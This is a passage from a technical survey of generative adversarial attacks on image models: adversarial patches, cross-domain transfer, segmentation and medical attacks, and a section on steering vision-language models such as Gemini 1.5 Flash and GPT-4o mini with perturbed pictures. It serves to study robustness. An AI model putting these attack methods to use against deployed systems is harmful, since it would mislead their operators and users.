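| ResNet-50 | 8 | DenseNet-121 | TTP, 37.5% | 44.5% |
| Four ResNets | 8 | DenseNet-121 | TTP, 63.2% | 92.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 16 | Average of six | CGNC, 52.8% | 3.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 16 | Average of six | CGNC, 58.4% | 9.9% |

The first four rows come from Zhao and colleagues, the last two from Chen and colleagues. TTP wins with one ResNet and a budget of 16, but loses with four surrogates or a smaller budget. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP needs a large enough budget to draw the target's features. Drawing those features would also make its changes easier to see, and *Two Heads Are Better Than One* found that TTP's perturbations look more suspicious to people than the noise-like perturbations from per-image attacks.

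The large gaps in the last two rows partly reflect the choice of surrogate. In their own tests, Zhao and colleagues also found Inception-v3 to be a poor surrogate for the Logit attack, with success rates of 2.9% to 5.3%. The low success rates with ResNet-152 are harder to explain. Against VGG-16, the Logit attack reached 62.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate in Zhao and colleagues' tests. With ResNet-152, it reached only 9.2% in Fang and colleagues' tests and 3.5% in Yang, Dong and colleagues' tests. Different network versions or attack settings may explain such a large difference, so CGNC's lead with ResNet-152 may be overstated.

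Generators have a clearer advantage in speed. Yang, Dong and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per picture for C-GSP and 3.9 seconds for the Logit attack, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The Logit attack is the better choice when there are only a few pictures to attack and several good surrogates are available, since it needs no training and works for any target class.

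## How does a generated patch differ from a full-image perturbation?

The generators described so far change almost every pixel value in a picture by a small amount. An adversarial patch is a small region that the attacker can fill with any pixel values, while the rest of the picture stays the same. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch*. They let the patch be visible because many systems process pictures without a person checking each one.

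In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 50 by 50 patch covers 5% of the area and contains 7,500 of the 150,528 color values. Changing every value in the image by 10 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 3,880. A patch with the same norm would change each of its values by about 45, but a patch attack can change them by as much as 200.

### Pasting instead of projecting

In the common training loop, the attacker projects the generator's output into the perturbation budget. For a patch, pasting replaces this step. Let x be the clean picture, p the patch on a blank canvas of the same size, and m a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The altered picture is

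x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p,

computed separately for each pixel value. The surrogate's gradient reaches the generator only through the values under the mask, and those values only have to stay within the valid range.

The mask can also take values between 0 and 1, which makes the patch partly transparent. With a mask value of 0.6, a clean pixel value of 200 and a patch pixel value of 50 combine to give 110. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, found that patches covering 5% or 10% of a face picture were almost as effective with a mask value of 0.6 as with a value of 1.

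The attacker also has to decide where the patch goes. Brown and colleagues wanted a single patch that works anywhere, so they chose p to maximise the average of

log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)),

where A pastes the patch into picture x at position l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. Each training step draws these at random, so the patch cannot rely on one background or one position. They optimised the patch directly, without a generator. The price of this generality is size: Brown and colleagues noted that such a patch must be much larger than one made for a single picture and a known position.

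### PS-GAN: a patch that suits its surroundings

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, trained a generator to make patches that look as if they belong in the image. Their method, PS-GAN, starts from a seed patch, which is an ordinary small picture chosen by the attacker. For traffic signs, the seeds were hand-drawn scrawls, since real signs often carry graffiti. For ImageNet photographs of monkeys, dogs, cats and dining tables, they were apples, oranges and baseballs. The generator, a U-Net, turns the seed into an adversarial patch of the same size, which covers about 1.5% of the image.

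The training loss has three parts:

- **GAN loss.** As in AdvGAN, this comes from a discriminator, which here judges the whole picture with the patch pasted in.
- **Patch loss.** This is ‖G(δ) − δ‖, the distance between the generated patch G(δ) and its seed δ.
- **Attack loss.** This is plain cross-entropy for the true label, which the generator learns to maximise.

Liu and colleagues describe the generator as receiving both the seed and the picture, but in their training algorithm it receives only the seed. The algorithm then pastes every generated patch into every picture in the batch, so 64 patches and 64 pictures give 4,096 combinations. The patch therefore cannot adapt to a particular picture, only to the kind of picture in the training set, and much of the match between patch and picture probably comes from the choice of seeds.

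The patch's position depends on the picture, because PS-GAN puts the patch where that picture's Grad-CAM map is strongest. Grad-CAM maps which regions of a picture support a classifier's decision. It weights each channel of a convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds up the weighted channels at each position, and sets negative totals to zero. With two channels weighted 0.5 and −0.2, activations of 4 and 5 give 1.0, while activations of 1 and 5 give −0.5, which becomes 0.

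Liu and colleagues checked this choice by training the attack at 64 fixed positions and measuring how much the patch had to differ from its seed to succeed half the time. The positions that needed the least distortion were in the region Grad-CAM had highlighted, although the researchers compared the distortion map with the Grad-CAM map only by eye.

The next table gives accuracy under attack. LaVAN is another patch that its makers optimised without a generator.

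| Patch | Traffic signs | ImageNet, four classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Unaltered seed | 85.6% | 67.6% |
| PS-GAN | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| PS-GAN with a weaker patch loss | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| Brown and colleagues' method | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| LaVAN | 3.1% | 4.7% |

Keeping the patch close to its seed clearly weakens the attack. In the seed row, an unaltered apple or baseball in the right place lowers the ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 20 points, so part of the effect there doesn't require an adversarial pattern. The differences between the last three rows are too small to rank the methods. Each attack result is close to a whole number of pictures out of 64, the batch size. If the test used only 64 pictures, PS-GAN and LaVAN differ by one picture on traffic signs.

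PS-GAN took about 0.11 seconds per patch, compared with 61 to 82 seconds for the two optimised patches. But Brown and colleagues' patch works on any picture, so the attacker has to optimise it only once.

Oddly, VY, a simpler traffic-sign classifier than VGG-16, was more vulnerable to patches trained on other classifiers than to patches trained on VY itself. Patches trained on VY reduced its accuracy to 12.5%, while those trained on six other classifiers reduced it to between 1.6% and 9.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater capacity of some of those six classifiers. VY may also just be easy to fool, in which case the results would be weak evidence of transfer to stronger classifiers.

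PS-GAN's patches may not look very natural. *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (2020) asked people whether pictures contained a synthetic patch. They said yes for 89.9% of pictures with a PS-GAN patch, 93.6% with Brown and colleagues' patch, and 12.2% with no patch. The rate for the study's own method, which trains a chain of GANs on one image, was 37.0%. The study proposes a competing method, but *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) also describes PS-GAN's patches as less realistic than real scrawls.

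### Learning where to put the patch

Li and Ji's method, GDPA, trains one generator to produce both the patch's pattern and its position for each image. Pasting the patch at whole-pixel positions gives no gradient for moving it, so GDPA allows fractional positions and blends neighbouring pixels. For example, if a patch value of 200 borders a value of 100, a shift of 0.3 pixels changes the 200 to 170. The loss then changes smoothly with the patch's position, so gradient descent can improve the position.

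The table compares learned with random positions by attack success rate in untargeted attacks.

| Pictures | Patch area | Random position | Learned position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2% | 58.8% | 76.4% |
| Faces | 10% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 1% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

A patch's position matters most when the patch is small and the images share a layout. On faces, the patches came to resemble eyes, noses and mouths, and GDPA placed them close to the real features.

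GDPA altered 470 pictures in 2.8 seconds, compared with 108 to 249 seconds for attacks with 50 steps. This speed makes it practical to train a classifier on such patches as a defence. Li and Ji's training raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy against LaVAN patches covering 5% of the picture from 0.1% to 53.2%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 76.6% to 62.2%.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) adapted PS-GAN's design to targeted attacks in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. As in PS-GAN, a U-Net alters a seed patch. Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 determines where the patch goes, and a loss on VGG-16's features, instead of a discriminator, keeps the patch similar to its seed. They call the attack black-box, but training requires the victim's gradients because the generator learns from the victim's probability for the target class.

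With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the targeted success rate on ResNet-50 was 97.8% with Grad-CAM placement and about 5% at the centre or at random positions. On the transformer ViT-B/32, central placement did better than Grad-CAM, at 98.0% against 33.4%. Some of this variation is probably training noise, since doubling the side of a centred patch lowered the success rate on DenseNet-121 from 91.5% to 79.7%, and a larger patch should be at least as strong. The random-position results for two of the transformers are also identical, which looks like a copying error. The case for Grad-CAM placement is stronger with the larger patches, where it gave at least 99.6% on the five classifiers from DenseNet-121 to ViT-L/16.

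### Searching a ready-made image generator

An attacker can also make a natural-looking patch by searching the latent space of a GAN that already produces natural pictures. The latent space is the set of input vectors that the GAN turns into pictures. As in most diffusion attacks, the attacker leaves the generator unchanged and optimises only its input.

*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) searches the latent spaces of BigGAN and StyleGAN2 for patches that fool object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. The search lowers the score of the highest-scoring "person" box in each picture, and once that box has weakened, another can take its place as the target. The search also keeps every entry of the latent vector within a limit τ. BigGAN was trained on vectors near zero, so raising τ makes the patch less realistic,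 though it strengthens the attack.

Hu and colleagues measured average precision, which combines missed and false detections, and set it to 100% for pictures without a patch. A patch resembling a dog reduced it to 8.7% on the detector used in the search. On a different detector, Faster R-CNN, the same patch reduced it to 60.0%, only slightly below the 61.5% for a plain grey square. A conspicuous patch from earlier work reduced it to 3.3% and 39.4% on the same two detectors.

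Averaging over transformations did not reliably help this search. Training with rotations improved the result on rotated patches from 13.4% to 10.2%, but worsened the result on unrotated ones from 8.7% to 15.1%. Training with random shifts gave no benefit even on shifted patches. Hu and colleagues suggest that the latent space may be too limited to contain a patch that withstands every transformation.

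Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, attacked classifiers with generated flower patches. They trained a GAN on 945 flower photographs without involving any classifier, then searched its latent space for a flower, called a TnT, that makes a classifier give a chosen label to any picture it is placed on. Flowers found with 100 pictures produced the target label on 94% to 95% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, but they covered 10% to 20% of the picture, roughly ten times the area of a PS-GAN patch.

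In a survey of 250 people, 90.0% of votes rated the TnTs natural, compared with 12.0% for Brown and colleagues' patches. However, participants saw the patches without a surrounding image, and a realistic flower can still look out of place on a photograph of a truck. PS-GAN's poor result came from a test that showed people the whole image, so the two results are not comparable.

TnTs also got past a defence on CIFAR-10, where a classifier trained to withstand patches kept 80.4% accuracy against a conventional adversarial patch but only 13.8% against a TnT of the same size. Training on one kind of patch evidently gives limited protection against another.

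When the patch doesn't need to look natural, Doan and colleagues also update the GAN's weights to fool the classifier. The image generator then becomes a perturbation generator that can turn different input vectors into different adversarial patches. The table shows which methods produce a new patch in one pass.

| Method | Work for a new patch | Choice of position |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Optimisation | Any position |
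| PS-GAN | One pass | Grad-CAM |
| GDPA | One pass | Same pass |
| Kazoom and colleagues | One pass | Grad-CAM |
| Hu and colleagues | Latent search | On each person |
| TnT | Latent search | Any position |
| TnT with updated GAN | One pass after training | Set by the attacker |

Only GDPA handles the whole task in one pass. Grad-CAM needs a forward and a backward pass through a classifier for each image, though that classifier need not be the one under attack. The searches are slow, but a TnT or one of Brown and colleagues' patches needs no further computation once the attacker has found it.

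### Covering an object or outweighing it

A patch can cover the object a classifier would have recognised, or leave it visible and add stronger evidence for another class. In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a "toaster" patch beside the banana, the model classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still visible.

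Doan and colleagues tested more systematically whether a patch works by covering the main object. Random flowers in the lower-right corner, covering about 20% of the picture, raised the error rate on 1,000 ImageNet pictures only from 21.1% to 30.5%. One TnT patch produced its target label 91.8% to 96.5% of the time at nine positions, including the corners. Covering the main object cannot explain this success rate, particularly since the attack had to produce one specific label.

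Brown and colleagues suggest that their patch exploits the way single-label classifiers learn. Each training picture has one correct label even if it shows several things, so the network learns to identify the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. The earlier picture had logits of 3 for "dog", 1 for "ball" and −2 for "car". If a patch adds a "toaster" logit of 8 and leaves the others unchanged, softmax gives "toaster" 99.2% and "dog" 0.7%. A multi-label classifier with the same logits assigns the labels "toaster", "dog" and "ball".

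A real patch may also change the other logits. While "dog" still has most of the probability, the targeted cross-entropy loss pushes the "dog" logit down almost as hard as it pushes the "toaster" logit up. Many classifiers also average their features over the whole image before the last layer, so a patch can lower the "dog" logit without covering the dog.

Brown and colleagues expected an object detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster and its detection of other objects to be unaffected, but they did not test this. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing it, using videos of two people standing side by side, only one of whom wore a patch. The detector found the person wearing the patch in 24% to 44% of cases, depending on the scene, and the other person in 100%. This supports the expectation for detectors, which score each region separately. None of these studies measured how many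 of the remaining objects a multi-label classifier still reports in an image where a patch has fooled a single-label classifier.

A patch made for a multi-label classifier can add false labels, remove true ones, or do both. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) protects each class's decision separately with an existing single-label defence, which checks whether any patch of a given size, anywhere in the picture, could change that decision. If a picture shows three objects and the check rules this out for two of them, the guaranteed recall, the share of the objects present that the classifier is guaranteed to report, is two thirds.

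On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the defended classifier's average precision was 85.3% on clean images and guaranteed to be at least 44.9% under any single patch. On PASCAL VOC, a similar dataset, the figures were 92.6% and 56.0%. The guarantees are lower bounds, so they do not measure the damage an actual patch would do.

Jacob and colleagues tightened the bounds by using the fact that a patch can be in only one place. Suppose a picture shows a dog and a ball, and a patch can make the classifier miss the dog only when placed in the left half and the ball only when placed in the right half. If each label is checked separately, both are vulnerable and the guaranteed recall is zero. But no single patch can remove both, so the classifier will always report at least one of them.

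## Does a generator trained on one kind of image work on other images and tasks?

Most of the generators so far were trained on ImageNet photographs and attacked ImageNet classifiers. A real attacker may have neither the victim's training pictures nor a classifier with the same classes, so researchers also test generators under other conditions. They often use "cross-domain" for any of three changes: the generator's training pictures differ from the pictures it later alters, the victim uses different labels from the surrogate, or the victim performs another task, such as labelling every pixel.

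### CDA: paintings, comics and chest X-rays

*Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* reports that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images fool ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time. The generators with these rates were trained against an ImageNet classifier as their surrogate, so the attack still relied on ImageNet even though the training images came from elsewhere.

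The published fooling rates near 99% are for paintings and comics, and they were measured on the surrogate (the classifier the generator was trained against) or a closely related model. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 on 99.6% of images and VGG-19 on 99.0%, but ResNet-152 on only 47.9%. X-rays appear only in a harder test, where Naseer and colleagues replaced the surrogate with CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays.

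The table gives fooling rates on VGG-19 at a budget of 10. The ImageNet surrogate is ResNet-152.

| Surrogate | Generator's training pictures | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | ImageNet | 93.3% |
| ImageNet classifier | Comics | 88.8% |
| ImageNet classifier | Paintings | 85.9% |
| CheXNet | Comics | 48.5% |
| CheXNet | Paintings | 47.1% |
| CheXNet | Chest X-rays | 40.8% |
| None (Gaussian noise) | – | 23.6% |

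The attack loses 4 to 7 points when only the training pictures change. Changing the surrogate to CheXNet removes about 40 more, and noise alone accounts for over half of the points that remain with X-ray pictures.

The two surrogates' different architectures probably don't explain the difference in results. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a CDA generator against DenseNet-169, which has a similar architecture to CheXNet but was trained on ImageNet, and it reduced VGG-19's accuracy to 7.9%. The CheXNet generators reduced it only to between 46% and 50%.

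Other classifiers were harder to fool. A generator trained on X-rays against CheXNet had a fooling rate of 22.0% on ResNet-50, compared with 18.1% for noise, and 20.5% on DenseNet-121, compared with 17.1% for noise. Training on comics gave higher rates of 33.7% and 31.8%. Naseer and colleagues point out that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture and X-rays contain little of it, so a generator trained on X-rays may have little chance to learn how to disturb texture.

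The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of about 88% for the X-ray generator. That figure is for a budget of 32, at which noise alone changes 61.1% of VGG-19's predictions.

### BIA: from ImageNet to seven other datasets

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested BIA's transfer in the opposite direction. They assumed that an attacker would start with ImageNet because it is large and its classifiers are freely available. They trained each generator on ImageNet pictures against an ImageNet classifier, then used it on pictures from seven other datasets to attack classifiers trained on those datasets, so both the pictures and the labels were new.

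Four of the datasets are coarse-grained, meaning their classes look quite different from one another. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain everyday objects and animals, and SVHN contains photographed digits. Images in these four datasets are 32 by 32 pixels, except in STL-10, where they are 96 by 96. The three fine-grained datasets have classes that are easy to confuse. They cover 200 kinds of bird, 196 kinds of car and 100 kinds of aircraft, in images of 448 by 448 pixels.

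The next table gives accuracy under attack on the coarse-grained datasets, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10.

| Dataset | No attack | CDA | BIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 66.4% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 32.4% | 22.5% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% |

BIA removes more than two thirds of the accuracy on CIFAR-100 but very little on SVHN. Image size can't fully explain these differences. Smaller images give an attacker fewer values to change, but STL-10's images are larger than CIFAR's and its classifier held up much better. The comparison has no noise baseline, so we don't know whether BIA did better on SVHN than random noise would have.

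On the fine-grained datasets, the same generator left the average accuracy of 51.1% given earlier.

### Two modules for unfamiliar pictures

Zhang, Li and colleagues added two optional modules to BIA. Random normalisation deals with differences in brightness and contrast between datasets. The standard deviation of SVHN's pixel values, for example, is about half that of ImageNet's. During training, the module changes both the clean and the altered picture before they reach the surrogate:

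RN(x) = σ × (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ.

Here μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation for each colour. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the module draws μ′ at random around 0.50 and σ′ around 0.75, both with a standard deviation of 0.08. The surrogate then subtracts μ and divides by σ as usual, which leaves (x − μ′) / σ′, so the image is normalised with random values instead of ImageNet's.

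It also reduces contrast. In the red channel, σ is 0.229, so a σ′ of 0.75 shrinks differences between pixel values to 31% of their original size. If the clean and altered pictures get the same random values, the perturbation shrinks by the same factor. The generator therefore has to learn perturbations that work even when weakened, which may matter more than the variety of pictures. Centring σ′ on 0.25 would make the contrast vary more, but in the ablation it weakened the attack, leaving accuracy on the fine-grained datasets 3.2 points higher than centring it on 0.75 did.

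The other module, domain-agnostic attention, deals with channels that respond to the wrong part of an unfamiliar picture. At each position in the attacked layer, it averages the clean picture's activations over all C channels:

A = |f₁ + f₂ + … + f_C| / C.

The generator then minimises cos(A ⊙ f, A ⊙ g), where f and g are the activations for the clean and altered images. This is BIA's cosine similarity with each activation first multiplied by the value of A at its position.

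Suppose a layer has three channels, with activations of 6, 0 and 3 at a position on a bird and 0, 3 and 0 at a position in the background. Averaging over the channels gives an A of 3 on the bird and 1 in the background. Because A multiplies both f and g, the bird's position gets nine times the weight in their dot product. A single channel that responds in the wrong place therefore has little influence, and the generator gains most by disturbing positions where the total response is strong.

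The table compares the modules by average accuracy under attack. The first two rows average over four surrogates and the last over two.

| Victims | No attack | BIA | With random normalisation | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 85.4% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
| Fine-grained | 90.9% | 46.5% | 39.3% | 36.4% |
| ImageNet | 74.2% | 18.5% | 12.6% | 13.5% |

Attention helps most on birds, cars and aircraft but not at all on the coarse-grained datasets. Random normalisation helps everywhere, though its gain on the coarse-grained datasets, which appeared with all four surrogates, is small. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, ordinary data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) weakened the attack, raising fine-grained accuracy from 58.7% to 62.3%, while random normalisation lowered it to 47.8%.

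The random normalisation and attention modules don't always work well together. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, using both lowered fine-grained accuracy to 35.8%, a larger drop than either achieved alone, but random normalisation alone worked better against coarse-grained victims. With DenseNet-169, the combination was less effective. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that random normalisation weakens this network's response to the main object, which the attention module depends on.

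### Segmentation: a label for every pixel

A segmentation model assigns a label, such as "road" or "car", to every pixel. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked one with GAP by replacing the target class with a map of target labels. If pⱼ(tⱼ) is the probability that the model gives to the target label of pixel j, the cross-entropy summed over the pixels is

H = −Σⱼ log pⱼ(tⱼ),

and the generator minimises log H, as it does for a classifier. Averaging over the pixels instead of summing would not affect training, because dividing H by a fixed number only subtracts a constant from log H.

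They tested this on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, using 1,024 by 512 pixel images and a segmentation model called FCN-8s. At a perturbation budget of 10, a single universal pattern made the model assign the target label to 92.1% of pixels, compared with 91.0% for an earlier iterative method. Perturbations made separately for each image reached 96.3%. The universal pattern came to resemble the target label map.

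The attack used the same target map for every picture. Street scenes have similar layouts, with road at the bottom, so some pixels may have had their target label before the attack. Poursaeed and colleagues don't report how many did. They trained the generator on Cityscapes against FCN-8s itself, so the experiment shows that GAP works on segmentation after retraining, but not whether a generator trained against a classifier would transfer to segmentation.

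### Medical diagnosis

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, also retrained GAP's generator against each model they attacked. The models detect melanoma, diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease) and 14 chest diseases. The objective differs little from GAP's. The generator minimises the log probability of the true diagnosis, which is plain cross-entropy without GAP's extra logarithm.

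The chest model, a version of CheXNet, is a multi-label classifier, so one X-ray can have several true diagnoses. The published formula handles this only by summing the log probabilities of the diseases present. Taken literally, it gives the generator no training signal on a healthy X-ray and does not directly reward adding a false diagnosis.

| Victim | No attack | Generator, budget 11 | Per-image attack, budget 4 |
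|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 87.5% | 21.9% | 0.0% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 89.0% | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| Chest diseases | 86.5% | 39.5% | 45.5% |

These are accuracies under attack. On the two single-label models, four steps of a per-image attack with less than half the generator's budget reduced accuracy more than the generator did.

On the chest model, the generator more than halved accuracy but lowered the AUC only from 0.807 to 0.748. The AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, regardless of the cut-off. The generator seems to have moved many scores across the cut-off without changing their order much, so a different cut-off might restore some of the lost accuracy. The per-image attack reduced the AUC to 0.308, so it mostly reversed the ranking.

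Xu and colleagues' version of CheXNet started from ImageNet weights. If the version used for CDA did too, even that surrogate was partly related to the ImageNet models under attack.

### Face recognition

A face recognition system usually compares faces instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. It finds and crops the face, turns it into a vector called an embedding, and checks how close that embedding is to those of known people. An attacker who wants to avoid recognition pushes the altered face's embedding away from that of the original face. One common loss is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which has the same form as BIA's loss but applies to the network's final output.

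Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested three attacks with objectives of this kind on 3,000 pictures of 300 people. The attacker had the victim's embedding network but not always its face detector, which decides where to crop. One attack, LowKey, succeeded on every picture when the detectors matched, but on only 22% with the worst mismatch. Training on several detectors and resizing methods together improved success by up to 27%.

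All three are per-image attacks, but a generator could learn from the same loss and would probably need the same variety of crops during training. According to Croft and colleagues, existing generative attacks on faces tend to change make-up, expression or lighting, without a fixed limit on how much the image can change.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and can answer questions about a picture in free-form text. It has no list of classes for an attacker to pick a target from. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) replaced the class label with a target picture, represented by its CLIP embedding. If the target shows a bus, an altered picture of a dog should lead the model to describe a bus.

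Their generator receives only the target's embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and turns it into a perturbation. Because it does not take the image as input, it produces a universal perturbation for each target.

Training requires no labels:

1. CLIP's frozen image encoder computes an embedding zᵢ for each of the n pictures in a batch.
2. The generator turns each embedding into a perturbation.
3. The method adds each perturbation to other pictures from the batch, in five different shuffles.
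4. The encoder computes the embedding aᵢ of each altered picture, and the loss rewards a match with the target's embedding.

The loss for target i is

−log [ e^(zᵢ·aᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zᵢ·aⱼ/τ) ].

This is cross-entropy again, with the other altered pictures in the batch in place of the wrong classes. The temperature τ falls from 1 to 0.07 early in training. If a target has a similarity of 0.8 with its own altered picture and 0.6 with one other altered picture, the fraction is 0.55 at a temperature of 1 and 0.95 at 0.07. Lowering the temperature concentrates the loss on the other altered pictures most similar to the target.

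Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained the generator on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, then fine-tuned it on smaller datasets with two more surrogates. They tested it on two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, with 100 target pictures and a budget of 16. Gemini rated the target's text as relevant to the altered picture in 31% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 38%. The best per-image attack in the comparison reached 5% on Gemini and 28% on GPT-4o mini. These rates include answers of "partially relevant", so they don't measure how often the models described the target.

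AnyAttack needed its extra surrogates to beat the best per-image attack. In a test of whether a victim model matches altered pictures with the target's description, AnyAttack scored 44.8% with them and 17.5% without them, while the best per-image attack scored 24.8%.

A target picture also gives the attacker less control than a sentence would. *VisInject* (2026) notes that AnyAttack has no built-in way to make the victim produce a particular phrase. *DarkLLM* (2026) accepts instructions in ordinary language, which a language model uses to direct the perturbation. The same system handles targeted, untargeted and segmentation attacks.

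Per-image attacks on these models have also improved. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of up to 93% on commercial models without querying them. The method first uses an open model's answers to find the parts of a picture most worth changing. Its test differs from AnyAttack's, so the rates are not comparable. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) explores combining the two approaches, with a trained network supplying the starting point for a per-image attack.

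### Which change costs the most?

BIA's generator trained against DenseNet-169 lowered average accuracy by 62 points on ImageNet classifiers, by 62 on fine-grained classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, and by only 19 on the coarse-grained datasets. New labels alone therefore seem to weaken the attack little when the victim still classifies detailed photographs, although the fine-grained classifiers may use features learned from ImageNet.

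Adding surrogates does not close the gap. Training BIA against four ImageNet classifiers instead of VGG-16 alone lowered the accuracy of one bird, one car and one aircraft classifier by a further 23 to 24 points each. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN, accuracy fell by only a further 0.5 to 4.6 points. All four surrogates were trained on ImageNet, so they probably had the same blind spots.

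Generators trained on a narrow dataset transfer less well. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a BIA generator on 5,794 bird pictures against a bird classifier. Its attacks left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 82.6%, compared with 57% to 72% for generators trained on ImageNet. The small number of pictures may partly explain this, but CDA's results suggest that the surrogate matters more, since generators trained on paintings or comics did well as long as the surrogate was trained on ImageNet.

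Attacks therefore lose the most success when the surrogate was trained on a different kind of image than the victim. How much they lose on a new task is still largely unknown, because the attacks on segmentation and medical models retrained the generator against the victim, which avoids the transfer problem.

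## What is the single-object assumption, and where does it enter?

Most generative attacks rely on the single-object assumption, the premise that an image has one dominant object and one label to change. It fails for a street photograph of a person with a bike, or a chest X-ray that shows two diseases. The assumption can enter an attack through the training images, the surrogate model's output, the loss or the measure of success. An attacker can drop it in one of these places and keep it in the others.

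### Four places to look

The training images usually come from ImageNet, which gives each image a single label. The generator receives only the pixels, so the label affects training only if the loss uses it.

The surrogate's softmax lets one class gain probability only if others lose it. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attack on a single-label classifier switches one label on when it switches another off. In a multi-label classifier, the same attack may change none, some or all of the other labels. Classifiers trained on ImageNet don't have to use softmax. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, trained a ResNet-50 on it with a separate sigmoid for each class. After 270 passes through the data, accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 76.9% with softmax. An attacker could use such a classifier as the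 surrogate.

GAP and CDA compute their losses against one reference class per image. Any other object in the image affects the loss only through its class's share of the softmax.

The usual measures of success depend only on the top label. Success criteria for multi-label classifiers can be almost as lenient. *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines an untargeted attack as successful if at least one label changes, however many objects the classifier still labels correctly.

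### A person and a bike

Suppose a picture shows a person and a bike but is labeled only "person", and a classifier produces logits of 5 for "person", 4 for "bike" and −3 for "car". Softmax turns these into 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002, so a single-label classifier predicts "person". A multi-label classifier with a logit threshold of 0, equivalent to 0.5 after the sigmoid, predicts both "person" and "bike".

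Now an attack lowers the "person" logit to 2 and leaves the others unchanged. The top label becomes "bike", with a probability of 0.88, so a single-label test counts the attack as a success. The multi-label classifier still reports both objects, because 2 and 4 are both above 0.

Cross-entropy encourages this kind of result. Its gradient is −0.27 on the "person" logit and 0.27 on the "bike" logit, so a generator that learns to increase the loss raises "bike" as strongly as it lowers "person". This changes the top label efficiently, but it makes the bike easier to detect.

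GAP's other loss, which pushes the classifier's prediction towards the least likely class, does better here. With "car" as the target, it lowers the probabilities of "person" and "bike" and raises that of "car". But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5 for "person", 4 for "bike" and 20 for "car" would satisfy this loss almost perfectly. A multi-label classifier would still report all three objects.

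### What binary cross-entropy changes

Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the losses:

H = −Σₖ [ yₖ log σ(bₖ) + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − σ(bₖ)) ].

Here bₖ is the logit of class k, σ is the sigmoid, and yₖ is 1 if the picture shows that class and 0 if not. The derivative of H with respect to bₖ is σ(bₖ) − yₖ. To increase H, the generator therefore has to lower the logit of every class present and raise the logit of every class absent.

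On the clean picture, the gradients are −0.007 for "person", −0.018 for "bike" and 0.047 for "car". They all have the right sign, but they are small because the classifier is confident, which is the same weakness that plain cross-entropy has. Subtracting the clean logits, as CDA does, would help here too, because the differences all start at zero, where the sigmoid is 0.5, so every label would start with a gradient of size 0.5.

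The largest of the three gradients belongs to "car", which is not in the picture. COCO has 80 classes, so a picture with objects from two classes has 78 absent classes that can add to the loss. An attacker who only wants to hide objects can restrict the sum to the classes that are present.

The table compares the two losses on several invented outcomes. The logits are in the order "person", "bike", "car".

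| Logits | Top label | Objects reported | Cross-entropy for "person" | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, −3 (clean) | person | person, bike | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 2, 4, −3 | bike | person, bike | 2.13 | 0.19 |
| −5, 4, −3 | bike | bike | 9.00 | 5.07 |
| −1, −2, −3 | person | none | 0.41 | 3.49 |
| −1, −2, 1 | car | car | 2.17 | 4.75 |

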